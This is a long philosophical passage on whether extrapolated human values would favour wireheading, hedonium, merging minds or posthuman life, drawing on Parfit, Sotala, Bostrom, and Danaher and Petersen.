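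Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) objects on scientific grounds, arguing that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking, so people can want things apart from the pleasure they bring. A reader replied that a good machine would then have to stimulate both systems. The reply is fair, because Muehlhauser's evidence counts against the claim that people seek only pleasure but does not rule out the broader claim that they seek only certain states of their own brains.

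### Whether understanding an attachment removes it

Even if feelings explain every attachment, people may keep their attachments after learning this. A woman who learns that she loves her home town only because she grew up there and it came to make her feel safe would probably go on loving it. She has no objection to that reason, whereas someone who drops a cause on learning that he only wanted to impress a friend dislikes his motive. If this is the difference, explanations remove attachments only when people already disapprove of what they learn. Someone would disapprove of every attachment that rests on feelings only if she already thought that feelings were all that mattered, and the argument was supposed to bring her to that view.

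An argument that discredits values by explaining their origins can also discredit the value of pleasure. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, which LessWrong's *Complexity of value* summarises, Yudkowsky traces the variety of human values to evolution and sees no reason to expect evolved values to be simple. Natural selection gave people their enjoyment of sugar in much the same way as it gave them their love for their children. If learning this were a reason to give up the love, it would also be a reason to give up the attachment to pleasure. A hedonist can answer that the value of pleasure doesn't depend on its origins, because a person in agony can feel that the agony is bad, whatever caused it. This is a strong reply, and it establishes that feelings matter, which pluralists accept.

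Changed circumstances may weaken attachments more than any explanation could. In 2010 someone who wanted a superintelligence to put everyone into permanent bliss argued that people distrust bliss because, in the present world, anyone who neglects their surroundings suffers for it. That distrust would serve no purpose if a superintelligence looked after everyone. In the discussion that followed, a participant who disliked the idea of wireheading admitted that if nothing he did could make any difference, he might as well accept. He was only guessing about himself, but many people refuse bliss partly because others need them, and that reason would disappear if machines did everything better.

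Today's drugs are an exception to the claim that direct stimulation is the most efficient way to produce the feelings. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, with repeated use each dose has less effect, and the opposite mood follows when the drug wears off. Too much of something calming brings long periods of low-level anxiety, and too much of something exciting brings low-level depression. A superintelligence able to redesign brains could presumably change these responses.

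### Knowing what bliss is like

A second route to wireheading doesn't assume hedonism. Most idealisations give people full information, which would include knowing what perfect bliss feels like. In January 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked people who said they didn't want to be wireheaded how they could know without having tried it. He compared them to someone who has never felt much pain and so agrees to a year of torture in exchange for an extra year of ordinary life. That person would be making a mistake, and people who turn down bliss might be making a similar one.

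Kaj Sotala, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010). He first attributed to Dai the argument that our wireheaded selves would probably prefer to be wireheaded. He later added a correction, because Dai had actually said that a friendly AI might tell us we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like.

The argument that Sotala first attributed to Dai is bad, as his example of "anti-wireheading" shows. In it, surgeons rewire a man so that he feels excruciating pain but wants it to continue, and tries to bring it back whenever it stops. His later wishes do not show that he was wrong to refuse the operation. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* counts only current preferences for a similar reason, since someone forced into wireheading might afterwards object even more strongly to its ending.

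The example does not refute Dai's actual argument. He sorted changes in what people want by their causes. He thought a change was acceptable if it came from settling a logical question, learning new evidence or correcting a past miscalculation, and unacceptable if it came from a new miscalculation or brain damage. Changes caused by forgetting something or deliberately altering one's brain could be acceptable or unacceptable. He counted learning what bliss feels like as new evidence. An AI could likewise ask what the man would want if he knew how anti-wireheading felt, and he would obviously refuse it.

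Sotala answered by distinguishing abstract from vivid knowledge of wireheading. People already know in the abstract that it would be the best feeling possible, but he doubted that an AI could fully add the vivid knowledge to anyone's mind, because remembering happiness does not make a person as happy as she was at the time. The memory may bring back a little of the feeling, or it may bring longing, sorrow that the feeling is over, or nothing. He thought that an AI that added only the bare memory would leave her preferences as they were. If it also added the longing, it would be hard to say whether it had informed her or given her a new desire.

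Dai then asked Sotala to imagine a red and a blue ice cream of different flavours. Sotala knows only their colours and likes red, but an AI predicts that he would choose the blue one if he knew how they tasted. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he already wanted the one that tasted better. But someone could want the best ice cream that was not blue, and learning about the taste would not change her mind. Similarly, a person could want the best possible life as long as its enjoyment did not come from wireheading. Sotala allowed that telling people exactly how good the bliss was might persuade a few.

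Another participant thought such a condition neurotic. He argued that wireheading has no sharp boundary and that people would welcome most small improvements to their minds. Each improvement would make the next look desirable, until they were one step from total bliss and could see that it was the right way to be. His argument has the same weakness as Armstrong's path to destroying all life, since the steps may replace people's values.

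The best reply to Dai came from two of Sotala's readers. One had refused to try sushi and then found that he loved it. The other explained that people who refuse sushi wrongly expect to dislike it, while people who refuse wireheading usually expect, correctly, to enjoy it immensely, so their refusal does not depend on a false prediction. Dai could still say that they underestimate how much they would enjoy it, just as healthy people may underestimate agony. Learning the true amount would give them a reason to change their minds only if they would give up their other values for a large enough pleasure.

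The philosopher who devised galaxy Joe describes a harder case. People who spend time in bliss machines regularly come out convinced that nothing is better than being in one. The machines convince them by sending strong reward signals to their brains, but travel, good food and falling in love also work through reward signals. Suppose a woman cares more about other things now, but learns that the machines would convince her too. As with the novel that turns altruists into egoists, it is unclear whether her idealisation should include the experience.

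*Wireheading Done Right* is sympathetic to wireheading, but it gives a reason to distrust the judgement of people who try it and come out convinced. It reports that the energetic euphoria of stimulants draws attention to the present until that moment seems to be who the person really is. Ordinary life then looks like only a platform for a few moments of real joy. Someone could come away with this impression without having learned anything new about their friends or work. Sobel's ice-cream testers clean the palate between flavours. A fair test of bliss would similarly have to remove the craving while preserving the knowledge of what the bliss was like, and nobody knows whether this is possible.

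### How far pleasure would displace everything else

People who value pleasure among other things might still end up close to wireheading if pleasure became cheap enough. Suppose someone has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, h, and everything else she values, k. One unit of resources buys one unit of either. If the total value is

V = 3h + 2k,

she should spend all 100 units on pleasure. Each unit she moves from k to h costs her 2 and gains her 3, and this remains true down to the last unit. Weighting the other things more heavily does not protect them for long. With V = 2h + 3k she would at first spend nothing on pleasure, but once a unit of resources bought more than 1.5 units of it, she would switch everything to pleasure at once.

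Now suppose that

V = 3 ln h + 2 ln k,

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as its argument grows. The next unit of pleasure is worth 3/h, and the next unit of everything else is worth 2/k. She does best when these are equal, which happens at h = 60 and k = 40. If a unit of resources later buys 100 units of pleasure, the pleasure term becomes 3 ln(100h), where h now stands for the resources she spends on pleasure. This equals 3 ln 100 + 3 ln h. The extra amount, 3 ln 100, is the same however she divides her resources, so the best split is still 60 and 40. She gets a hundred times as much pleasure without giving up anything else.

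The logarithm does more than make returns diminish. Square roots also give diminishing returns, but they protect the other values much less:

| Total value | Share spent on pleasure when both cost the same | Share when pleasure costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3h + 2k | 100% | 100% |
| 3√h + 2√k | 69% | 99.6% |
| 3 ln h + 2 ln k | 60% | 60% |

With square roots, the loss of value from giving up everything else is limited, so enough pleasure can make up for it. If logarithms are used instead, the loss grows without limit as k approaches zero, and no amount of pleasure can make up for it. The extreme result therefore requires values that can substitute for one another without limit.

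The logarithmic case is equivalent to multiplying the two values, because whatever maximises 3 ln h + 2 ln k also maximises h³k². A future with no friendship or knowledge would then be worth nothing, however pleasant it was. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the possibility that value is a product of factors as one reason a nearly ideal future may be hard to reach. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* makes a similar point by comparing the loss of part of our values to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

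Nobody has measured which of these formulas comes closest to human values. *Nozick's experience machine* (2006), a post on an economics blog, suggests that people would make some trades. It asks at what age someone should enter the machine, and says that a dying person should obviously accept if the machine offered eighty more years of felt time. It also asks how many other people's lives entering would have to save before a reluctant person agreed. But a dying person may have little else to lose, so her choice does not tell us what she would do at thirty.

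Values that do not compete with pleasure could also lead to a mostly blissful universe. Suppose that 10 units of resources are enough to satisfy every other value completely, and that more pleasure is always better. Someone with 100 units would spend 90% of them on pleasure, and someone with a million units would spend 99.999%. In a related thought experiment, an alien has every human value plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with bliss. As long as he cannot fulfil this wish, he is hard to tell apart from an ordinary person. People with the resources of many galaxies might discover that additional resources would further only a few of their own values. If they kept a planet for everything else they loved, they might not regard the hedonium beyond it as a loss.

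### What hedonium would leave out

EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the term "hedonium" to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In that essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using far less energy than the animals do. He pairs hedonium with "dolorium", which is optimised for pain, and argues that the two would be equally efficient. Simon Knutsson disputes this, though he accepts that it may be possible to create beings with more intense pleasures and pains than humans have. The case for hedonium requires only that purpose-built hardware could produce much more pleasure per joule than people do, whether or not it could produce pain equally efficiently. This seems likely if machines can feel pleasure at all, since human brains use much of their energy for seeing, moving and remembering.

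Anyone maximising pleasure would remove whatever used energy without adding enough enjoyment, and might start by removing other people from each simulated life. If 1,000 simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental picture of the other 999, which makes 999,000 pictures. A thousand people each living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, would need to represent only trees and rocks. They might be lonelier, but the designer could adjust their moods or use the energy saved to create more of them. The designer might then remove most of each life, simulating the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal over and over without the years that led up to it. The experience that gives the most pleasure for the least energy might be that of an excitable butterfly drinking from a marigold, repeated across the universe.

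At present, only creatures with lives feel pleasure, so someone who wants more pleasure has to make lives go better. This may always be true. If consciousness requires beliefs, plans and a sense of oneself over time, hedonium would have to contain something like people. But if a hedonist hopes for this, and would be disappointed to learn that pleasure could be produced without lives and with fewer resources, then she cares about lives as well as pleasure.

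The same problem arises if the goal is to satisfy desires rather than to produce pleasure. Suppose that neurosurgeons could make a person want whatever was going to happen anyway. All her desires would come true with little effort. A designer working from scratch could create minds with a single, easily satisfied desire, and some writers use "utilitronium" broadly enough to include such minds.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought expects the two theories to diverge as technology improves. A life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences, and might even get worse by the other theory's standards. Superintelligent advisers could let everyone run billions of simulated reflections, but Forethought does not expect this to produce agreement. Some people might therefore choose bliss after faithful reflection, while others still rejected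 it.

People who did choose hedonium might think almost any other future a terrible waste. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, compares the value of futures by the gambles that people should accept. The ideal future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the ideal and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the other future. Suppose that hedonium would produce a thousand times as much pleasure as a flourishing human civilisation with the same resources. A hedonist who maximised expected pleasure would then prefer a 1% chance of hedonium and a 99% chance of extinction to the certainty of that civilisation.

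### Happier lives instead of uniform bliss

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, proposes a different use of the same technology. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he predicts that within a few centuries genetic engineering and nanotechnology could replace unpleasant states of mind with "gradients" of lifelong well-being. The gradients are meant to carry information. Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −10 to +10, and engineers shift the range to between +70 and +90. Her worst day would then be better than the best day anyone has now. But burning her hand would take her from 90 to 70, so she would still pull it away, and an evening with friends would still feel better than an evening alone.

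Pearce's proposal preserves much of what people fear losing to wireheading. *Wirehead Hedonism* quotes the Dalai Lama as saying in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions, provided it did not impair intelligence or the critical mind. Pearce's proposal meets that condition. However, hedonism alone gives no lasting reason to stop at what Pearce proposes. If machines looked after everyone, nobody would need a drop in mood to warn them of danger, and a strict hedonist would want to raise everyone's mood from 70 to 90 and keep it there. Pearce's future is more stable if people also value responding to what happens around them.

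Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people could still live for in a "solved world", where machines can do every necessary task better than people and anyone can alter their own mind. He puts pleasure first and does not treat it as trivial. He also includes richly textured experiences, such as understanding and the appreciation of beauty, and activities worth doing for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. A machine could put the ball in, but the golfers' goal is to do it themselves. Other purposes come from ties to people and traditions, as when someone's friend wants her, not a machine, to do something. If people reflected on their values in such a world, they would have options besides bliss and pointless work.

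Yudkowsky rejects attempts to reduce value to one thing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he accepts part of what hedonists say. He would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw, and everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. But he intuitively gives full value only to things with both a subjective and an objective part, so a scientist's joy at a discovery is worth more if she has really discovered something. In his essays on "fun theory", he asks what kinds of happiness people would most want, given that many would decline an electrode in the brain's pleasure centres.

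He draws on a more general thesis, which LessWrong's *Complexity of value* states in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. The thesis is that no short program could describe human values, and that leaving out even one of them could ruin the future. A world designed around all our values except novelty, for example, might consist of people reliving one perfect experience for ever.

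This is a powerful objection to programming an AI to maximise pleasure. Arbital's *Complexity of value* warns that even an AI that had learned to do well on a small set of moral cases might fail on a larger set, because values have no simple core for it to discover. The objection is weaker against extrapolating our values, which starts from all of them but may still end with fewer.

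## The argument for merging minds and giving up separate selves

Reflection might also lead people to stop caring about being separate from one another. Most people think it matters enormously whether anyone alive next year will be them, so a merger of minds looks to them like mass death. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that this matters much less than they think. If people came to agree with him on reflection, the most natural objection to giving up separate selves would be much weaker, though they would still need some reason to want to do it.

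### Parfit on what a person is

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He thought a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected events, such as thoughts, sensations and actions. Many who disagree think each of us is something more, such as a soul. Parfit compared persons with nations. France exists, but not apart from its territory and its citizens living together in certain ways.

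If he is right, questions about identity may have no answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule covers the case, it is neither true nor false that this is the same club. Yet someone who knew what all the members had done would know everything about what happened to the club. Parfit calls such a question "empty".

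Parfit uses a series of imaginary operations to test most people's certainty that the question of their own survival could never be empty. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells with cells that make him slightly more like the actress Greta Garbo at thirty, so that he has a few apparent memories of her life and enjoys acting. In each further case they replace more. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and make a copy of Garbo from new matter, and nobody would say that Parfit had survived. If he must be either alive or dead in every case, then at some point a few extra cells make the difference between survival and death, and nobody could ever discover where. Parfit finds it easier to believe that the question is empty in the middle cases.

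He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention. Continuity needs only overlapping chains of these links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing she did at six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six.

### Division and fusion

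Parfit separates identity from what matters by imagining that people could divide. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a reprint of parts of the book, he imagines that he can split his mind in two at will. During a physics exam he does so for ten minutes, and each half of his brain tries a different calculation with the hand it controls. Neither half is aware of the other's thinking, though each can see what the other hand is writing. He then reunites his mind and seems to remember doing both calculations. It would be odd to say that he stopped existing for those ten minutes and that two new people, who existed only for that time, did the calculations.

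Parfit then imagines a permanent division. He is one of three identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body, and two people wake up with his character and apparent memories of his life. Since people have survived the loss of half their brains, he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded. He can hardly be just one of the two, because they are exactly alike. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, who could play tennis years later without recognizing each other. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither of them. But he argues that his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival contains, so he ought to regard the division as about as good as survival. Someone who thought it as bad as death would be like a man who refused a drug that would double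 his remaining years because he regarded taking it as dying.

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) had earlier discussed the reverse case, fusion. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and the one person who wakes up can seem to remember both lives. Desires are harder to combine. If one likes Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. But if one hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the new person will be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

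Parfit admits that regarding fusion as death is less absurd than regarding division as death, because the person who wakes up after fusion will not be wholly like either of the originals. But he offers two comparisons against the view that fusion is death. First, many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics and desires, and only the "very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as death. Second, people about to fuse would have as much control over what the new person did as people about to marry have over what the couple will do. They could choose their partners just as carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

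These comparisons work best for two well-matched people. If the new character is an equal blend of everyone who joins, each person contributes half of it in a pair, 1% in a group of a hundred, and almost nothing in a merger of eight billion. In that largest merger, nearly every taste and conviction would also be offset by an opposite one, so the merged mind might remember all eight billion lives but care about very little that any of those people cared about. Parfit holds that what matters in survival comes in degrees, so on his view a merger of everyone would preserve much less of each person than the fusion of a devoted couple.

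Anyone who accepts these cases has weaker self-interested reasons to refuse a merger. The fact that nobody afterwards will be her is not enough reason to refuse, because the same is true after a division, which she accepts is no disaster. She can still object that too little of her will continue.

### Why anyone would want to merge

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe what people might gain by merging their minds. A physicist may know something useful to an economist without either of them realising it, because noticing the connection takes deep knowledge of both fields. If their minds had merged, they could notice it easily. People in groups also tend to leave work to others, especially in large groups where one person's effort hardly shows, and they often duplicate work because they do not know what the others are doing. Merged minds could be sure of one another's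 commitment. Lovers might merge to express their loyalty, and a parent might link to a child to pass on experience.

These gains, combined with Parfit's view, are a reason to think that an extrapolation might recommend merging. People now put up with conflict, loneliness and duplicated work partly because they cannot avoid living separate lives, and partly because they think separateness is worth it. If they came to believe that the boundary between two people is no deeper than that between two nations, they might conclude that separateness does not justify these hardships. But the comparison also suggests a way to resist this conclusion. Many people who see nothing deep in the border between France and Spain would be sorry if the two countries became one, because they like having both.

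CEV might bring people closer together before anyone proposed a merger. Its clause about having "grown up farther together" requires it to model how people would affect one another, including the social forces that make them nicer, though Yudkowsky allows it to leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash television. After enough time together, the people in the model might agree about far more than they do now. By Parfit's standard, they would then lose less by merging, because fewer of their desires would cancel out. But influence doesn't merge people's minds, and two friends who have shaped each other for fifty years would usually want to stay separate.

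### How minds might be joined

The two halves of a human brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres. Patients whose corpus callosum was cut to treat severe epilepsy have seemed to end up with two streams of consciousness. Sotala and Valpola suggest doing the reverse to two people by connecting their brains directly. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. The implant that a patient used to control a robotic hand in 2006 had 96 electrodes. The result would probably be one mind that could use the knowledge of both brains but attend to only one thing at a time. If surgeons later cut the connection, there might again be two minds, neither with access to what the other knew.

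Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that could later link to other people's. They assume that nearly all of the cerebral cortex uses variations of one basic method to process information. As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers routed signals from young animals' eyes to the area that normally handles sound, and that area learned to represent what the animals saw. They also assume that different areas of the cortex reach a shared interpretation of the world by competing with and influencing one another, and that memories can move between areas. If these assumptions hold, an exocortex that worked in the same way could gradually become part of its owner's mind, probably over months or years. It might then keep several conscious trains of thought separate while letting them share memories. For people who had already uploaded their minds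 to a computer, linking two brains might be little harder than linking two parts of one brain.

Merging could also spread without anyone having reflected on whether it was good. Sotala and Valpola point out that an employer could make many copies of the best uploaded worker, so even small advantages would multiply quickly. If minds that did not care about preserving their identities gained an advantage by merging, they might come to dominate. Others might merge to form alliances. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could join one devoted to Sweden's, and neither could then betray the other. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. It argues that they could help to solve global coordination problems but might also override human values. An extrapolation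 that modelled centuries of people living together would therefore have to distinguish merging that spread because merged minds compete well from merging that people would choose after reflection.

### The moral case for a hivemind

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), Danaher and Petersen argue that merging could be good in itself. They distinguish rational unity, in which people share beliefs, desires and plans and act as one agent, from phenomenological unity, in which they see or feel the same thing. Both come in degrees, and close couples already have some rational unity. In what they call a broad hivemind, the members continue to exist and together form a further agent with some moral importance. In a narrow hivemind, the members have dissolved into the collective and nobody could recover them. To test the narrow version, Danaher and Petersen imagine a visit from a collective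 like the Borg, who absorb whole species by force in *Star Trek*, except that these visitors politely offer each human the choice of joining.

Danaher and Petersen argue that moral views have changed so much that people should be open to alternatives to individualism. This argument supports considering almost anything else as much as it supports considering a hivemind. They then give four reasons to want a hivemind. It would allow more intimacy, since even lovers cannot get inside each other's minds. It would solve problems better, since some scientific papers now need so many contributors that none of them understands the whole. It would make people more impartial. And it could give life more meaning by making people part of something larger that might outlive them, as companies outlive their founders.

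The argument from impartiality draws on Parfit, who wrote that he had once seemed imprisoned in himself. When he changed his view of identity, he wrote, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". His experience supports accepting reductionism better than it supports merging, because he came to feel closer to other people while remaining a separate person. Impartiality is also a virtue in dealing with others, and a mind that contained everyone would have no one else to deal with, so its concern for all its parts would be no more altruistic than a person's concern for their own body.

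Danaher and Petersen answer the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie, who argue that individualism is hard to escape. Korsgaard says that each of us has one body and must settle on one plan for it, whatever the truth about the self. Christie adds that humans are physically separate organisms, unlike the bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply that both arguments depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie accept. This is right, but it shows only that merging might become possible. Danaher and Petersen also call the hivemind only one desirable future among several, not the best.

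### What the reasons for merging support

People who merged could share information, goals, experiences or a single self, but most of the gains do not require all four. Sharing information alone would help the economist and prevent duplicated work. Sotala and Valpola allow for a light version in which one mind receives another's memories but keeps its own way of thinking.

Shared goals can prevent conflict, but not when each person wants something that only one of them can have. The two people who result from Parfit's division start with exactly the same desires. But if both want to elope with the same woman, and she wants only one companion, they will be rivals. They would avoid this if they cared about each other as much as about themselves, which they could do without merging their minds.

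Lonely people seem to need shared experience. Danaher and Petersen imagine a grandmother watching through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps, and people who can feel one another's emotions directly. The grandmother and the parent would still be two people who could talk about the experience afterwards.

Merging into a single self goes further. According to Parfit, hearing a bell strike and seeing ravens fly past the bell tower are united because there is one state of awareness of both. By that standard, a group becomes a single subject when one state of awareness includes everything its members experience. The strongest reason to merge this fully is trust, because two allies who had become one mind could not betray each other. But people who could inspect one another's intentions might get most of that benefit while remaining separate. Merging would be a strange cure for loneliness,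 because if everyone merged, the one remaining mind would have no company, though that might not bother it.

People might still merge their minds gradually. Danaher and Petersen expect people to welcome each improvement in communication, from sending messages by thought to sharing whole streams of experience, until the boundaries between minds blur. As with Armstrong's seven selves, approval of each step would not show that the people at the start would have approved of the outcome.

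### The separateness of persons and ordinary self-concern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that many people think it acceptable to maximise the good within one life but wrong to maximise it across lives. For example, a woman can sensibly endure a painful operation for her own later health, but a surgeon may not hurt her to improve someone else's. Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores this difference and treats a whole society as if it were one person. Nozick added that there is no larger being that makes a sacrifice for its own greater good, only different people, some of whom are harmed for the benefit of others.

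A merged mind would be such a larger being, so their objection would not apply to trade-offs within it. It does apply to the decision to merge, which people have to make while they are still separate. Suppose Ann and Bob merge, and Ann's love of music survives while Bob's religion disappears because it conflicts with stronger beliefs of hers. Even if the new person is much happier than either of them was, Bob may reasonably object beforehand that he would bear the loss.

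A reductionist might reply that if the boundary between lives is shallow, moving burdens from one person to another is no worse than moving them from someone's youth to her old age. But on Parfit's view the unity of a single life is shallow too, so one could equally conclude that it is unfair to burden a young woman for the sake of a distant older self who will barely remember her. Reductionism implies that the two cases are more alike than we thought, but not which of them we have been treating correctly.

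The philosopher Mark Johnston disputes an earlier step in Parfit's argument. He thinks people's special concern for themselves, their friends and their families never depended on believing in a deep self, so it can survive the discovery that there isn't one. He also thinks Parfit's reasoning would rule out too much. On his view, if identity cannot matter because it consists only of smaller facts, then nothing can matter in a world made of particles, since everything in it consists of facts about particles.

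A reductionist can answer that someone who knew everything about the particles in a man's brain might still learn something from being told that he was in pain, whereas someone who knows everything the club's members did learns nothing from being told that it is the same club. This is a good answer to the charge of proving too much, but Johnston's other point matters more for extrapolation. Better information removes only the concerns that depended on mistakes. A man who feared death because he believed in hell may stop fearing it if he loses that belief, but most people who want to see their children grow up have no theory of personal identity to correct. Parfit's own attitudes changed when he became a reductionist, and nobody knows how many people would react as he did.

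### Love, disagreement and the lack of a way back

Love and disagreement both seem to need two people. Danaher and Petersen dispute this in the case of intimacy, arguing that people who want it usually want to dissolve the boundaries between them, and that this wish has no built-in limit. But someone who wants to know her husband completely may also want him to remain a separate person, and she might choose that if she couldn't have both. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that a hivemind could count as a larger individual, with many of the values we associate with individuals. Several hiveminds could then love one another and argue. The objection that love needs two people therefore counts more against merging everyone into one mind than against merging people into a few thousand.

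Disagreement also helps catch mistakes. If two people each independently overlook a certain kind of error 10% of the time, they will both overlook it only 1% of the time. A merged mind with one set of memories and assumptions might overlook it 10% of the time, however many people had merged to form it. It could try to argue with itself, as individuals do, but it would draw its objections from the same memories as the beliefs it was questioning.

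Joining a narrow hivemind might resemble selling oneself into slavery, which many people think nobody can validly choose because the choice is irreversible. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is tragic partly because the slave remains an individual who knows she is not free, whereas nobody would remain in that position after dissolving into a hivemind. They think voluntary euthanasia is a closer comparison. If someone can rationally agree to die for something much better, such as an end to suffering, she can rationally agree to merge, and parts of her will even continue. But people who choose euthanasia are usually trying to escape a terrible life, whereas someone with a good life who merged would be giving it up for a benefit that a different being would enjoy.

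It is also unclear who could later judge the choice a mistake. A woman who regrets selling her house still exists to regret it, but a merged mind might have different standards from hers and be content with a result she would have considered bad. Danaher and Petersen sensibly advise people to try moderate degrees of merging before anything irreversible. A trial would help most if participants could still judge it by their original standards afterward. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether merged minds could split again, and whether splitting after a certain stage would cause serious damage.

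### How many people a merged mind is

Philosophers disagree even about how to count two people who fuse. Pruss (2018) lists four descriptions. One particular person may continue, though we do not know which. There may have been only one person all along, either wholly present in two places or half in each. Or fusion may end the existing person and create a new one. Pruss objects to the idea that fusing would mean you and I had always been one person, because the number of us today would then depend on what we did later.

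Uzquiano, in *Survival and Identity*, describes two ways to count people before a division. Strictly, there are two people who share all their earlier stages, but we can count them as one for as long as they share them. If we apply this to a merger of a billion people, we can count either a billion people who share the same present stages or one person.

The choice would matter in practice if a procedure like CEV gave weight to numbers. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 merge and the other 40 oppose what the merged mind wants, with everyone's wishes equally strong. If the merged mind counts once, it loses by 40 to 1, and people have a reason to stay separate to keep their influence. If it counts 60 times, it wins by 60 to 40, but then anyone who could copy herself a thousand times and merge with the copies might claim a thousand extra votes. Counting only the original people would prevent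 this, but would also require rules for how long their claims lasted and how to count people born later who joined the merged mind.

A merger may do less good if it reduces the total years of life. Parfit wrote that the simplest reason to think division better than ordinary survival is that it doubles the years to be lived. By the same reasoning, if two people with forty years left each were to fuse, eighty years of life would become forty, and the new person's years would have to be twice as good to make up for the loss. If eight billion people merged, those years would have to be eight billion times as good. A merged mind could avoid the loss by running billions of conscious streams at once, but the more those streams diverged, the more they would resemble the separate people who had merged.

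## The argument for leaving biological human life behind

If people could give up their biological bodies and brains and still be themselves, they would have less to fear from doing so than from merging. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to grow into such a life. He sets aside whether this is feasible, what it would cost and what it would do to society.

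Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which for him includes appreciating music and jokes), and enjoying life and responding well to other people. A biological human who was still fit at 300 would therefore count as posthuman. His argument supports leaving biological life behind only if brains limit these capacities and computers could extend them further. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains eventually.

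### From better health to a 170th birthday

People already make some effort to get small amounts of what Bostrom recommends, such as by buying cars with airbags, practising the piano and meditating to become calmer. Many say they do not want very long lives, but he doubts that they mean it. He cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding alcohol and stress. He suspects that respondents treated the first question as a game and the second as a real choice. He also gives weight to the views of people who have reached old age. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not have accepted even a slightly shorter life in exchange for excellent health.

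His evidence about thinking is weaker. He has the impression that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, whereas an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a poor person. He argues that if every gain up to the level of the best living musician is worth having, it would be odd if all further gains were worthless. But he concedes that some people may be good at music because they already cared so much about it. Their eagerness would then be poor evidence of what greater musical ability would be worth to anyone else.

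Bostrom imagines becoming posthuman as a series of steps. At first a person's bad knee heals, she follows difficult arguments more easily, and she plays the saxophone instead of watching four hours of television a day. By her 170th birthday she is listening to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and her friends speak a descendant of English that can express thoughts no present human could have. He thinks the early steps improve her life by any reasonable standard. But in those steps she also stops spending her weekends in the pub talking about football and finds new friends who discuss more significant things, which her old friends might not call an improvement.

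Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large country probably contains great riches. Similarly, the range of possible posthuman lives is much larger than the range of human ones, so the best possible life probably lies outside the human range. The worst probably does too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

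Bostrom admits that today's ninety-year-olds and virtuosos are not the perfectly informed and rational judges that some theories of value rely on, and that they might change their minds if they knew more. He is therefore, in effect, predicting the result of extrapolating human values from the views of the best judges available now.

### Which steps need the person to survive

Bostrom's first claim, that some posthuman lives could be good, could be true even if only strangers lived them. His claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us depends on our surviving the change. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. But Bloggs would gain nothing from a procedure that replaced his memories, goals and personality with Haydn's.

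Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman without losing their identity. The case is clearest for health. If doctors were about to stop someone's ageing overnight, she might worry that they would make a mistake, but not that she would cease to exist if they succeeded. When people gain greater intelligence or deeper feelings, he thinks they are most likely to keep their identity if they freely choose each gradual step, gain abilities without losing old ones, and keep their memories and many of their desires and friends. He does not require all these conditions, since people can emigrate or convert to another religion and remain themselves without meeting them all.

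He supports this with a dilemma about growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as a baby. If she is still the same person, she could also remain the same person after a similarly large change that made her posthuman. If she is not, losing one's identity in this strict sense is not a misfortune, because nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

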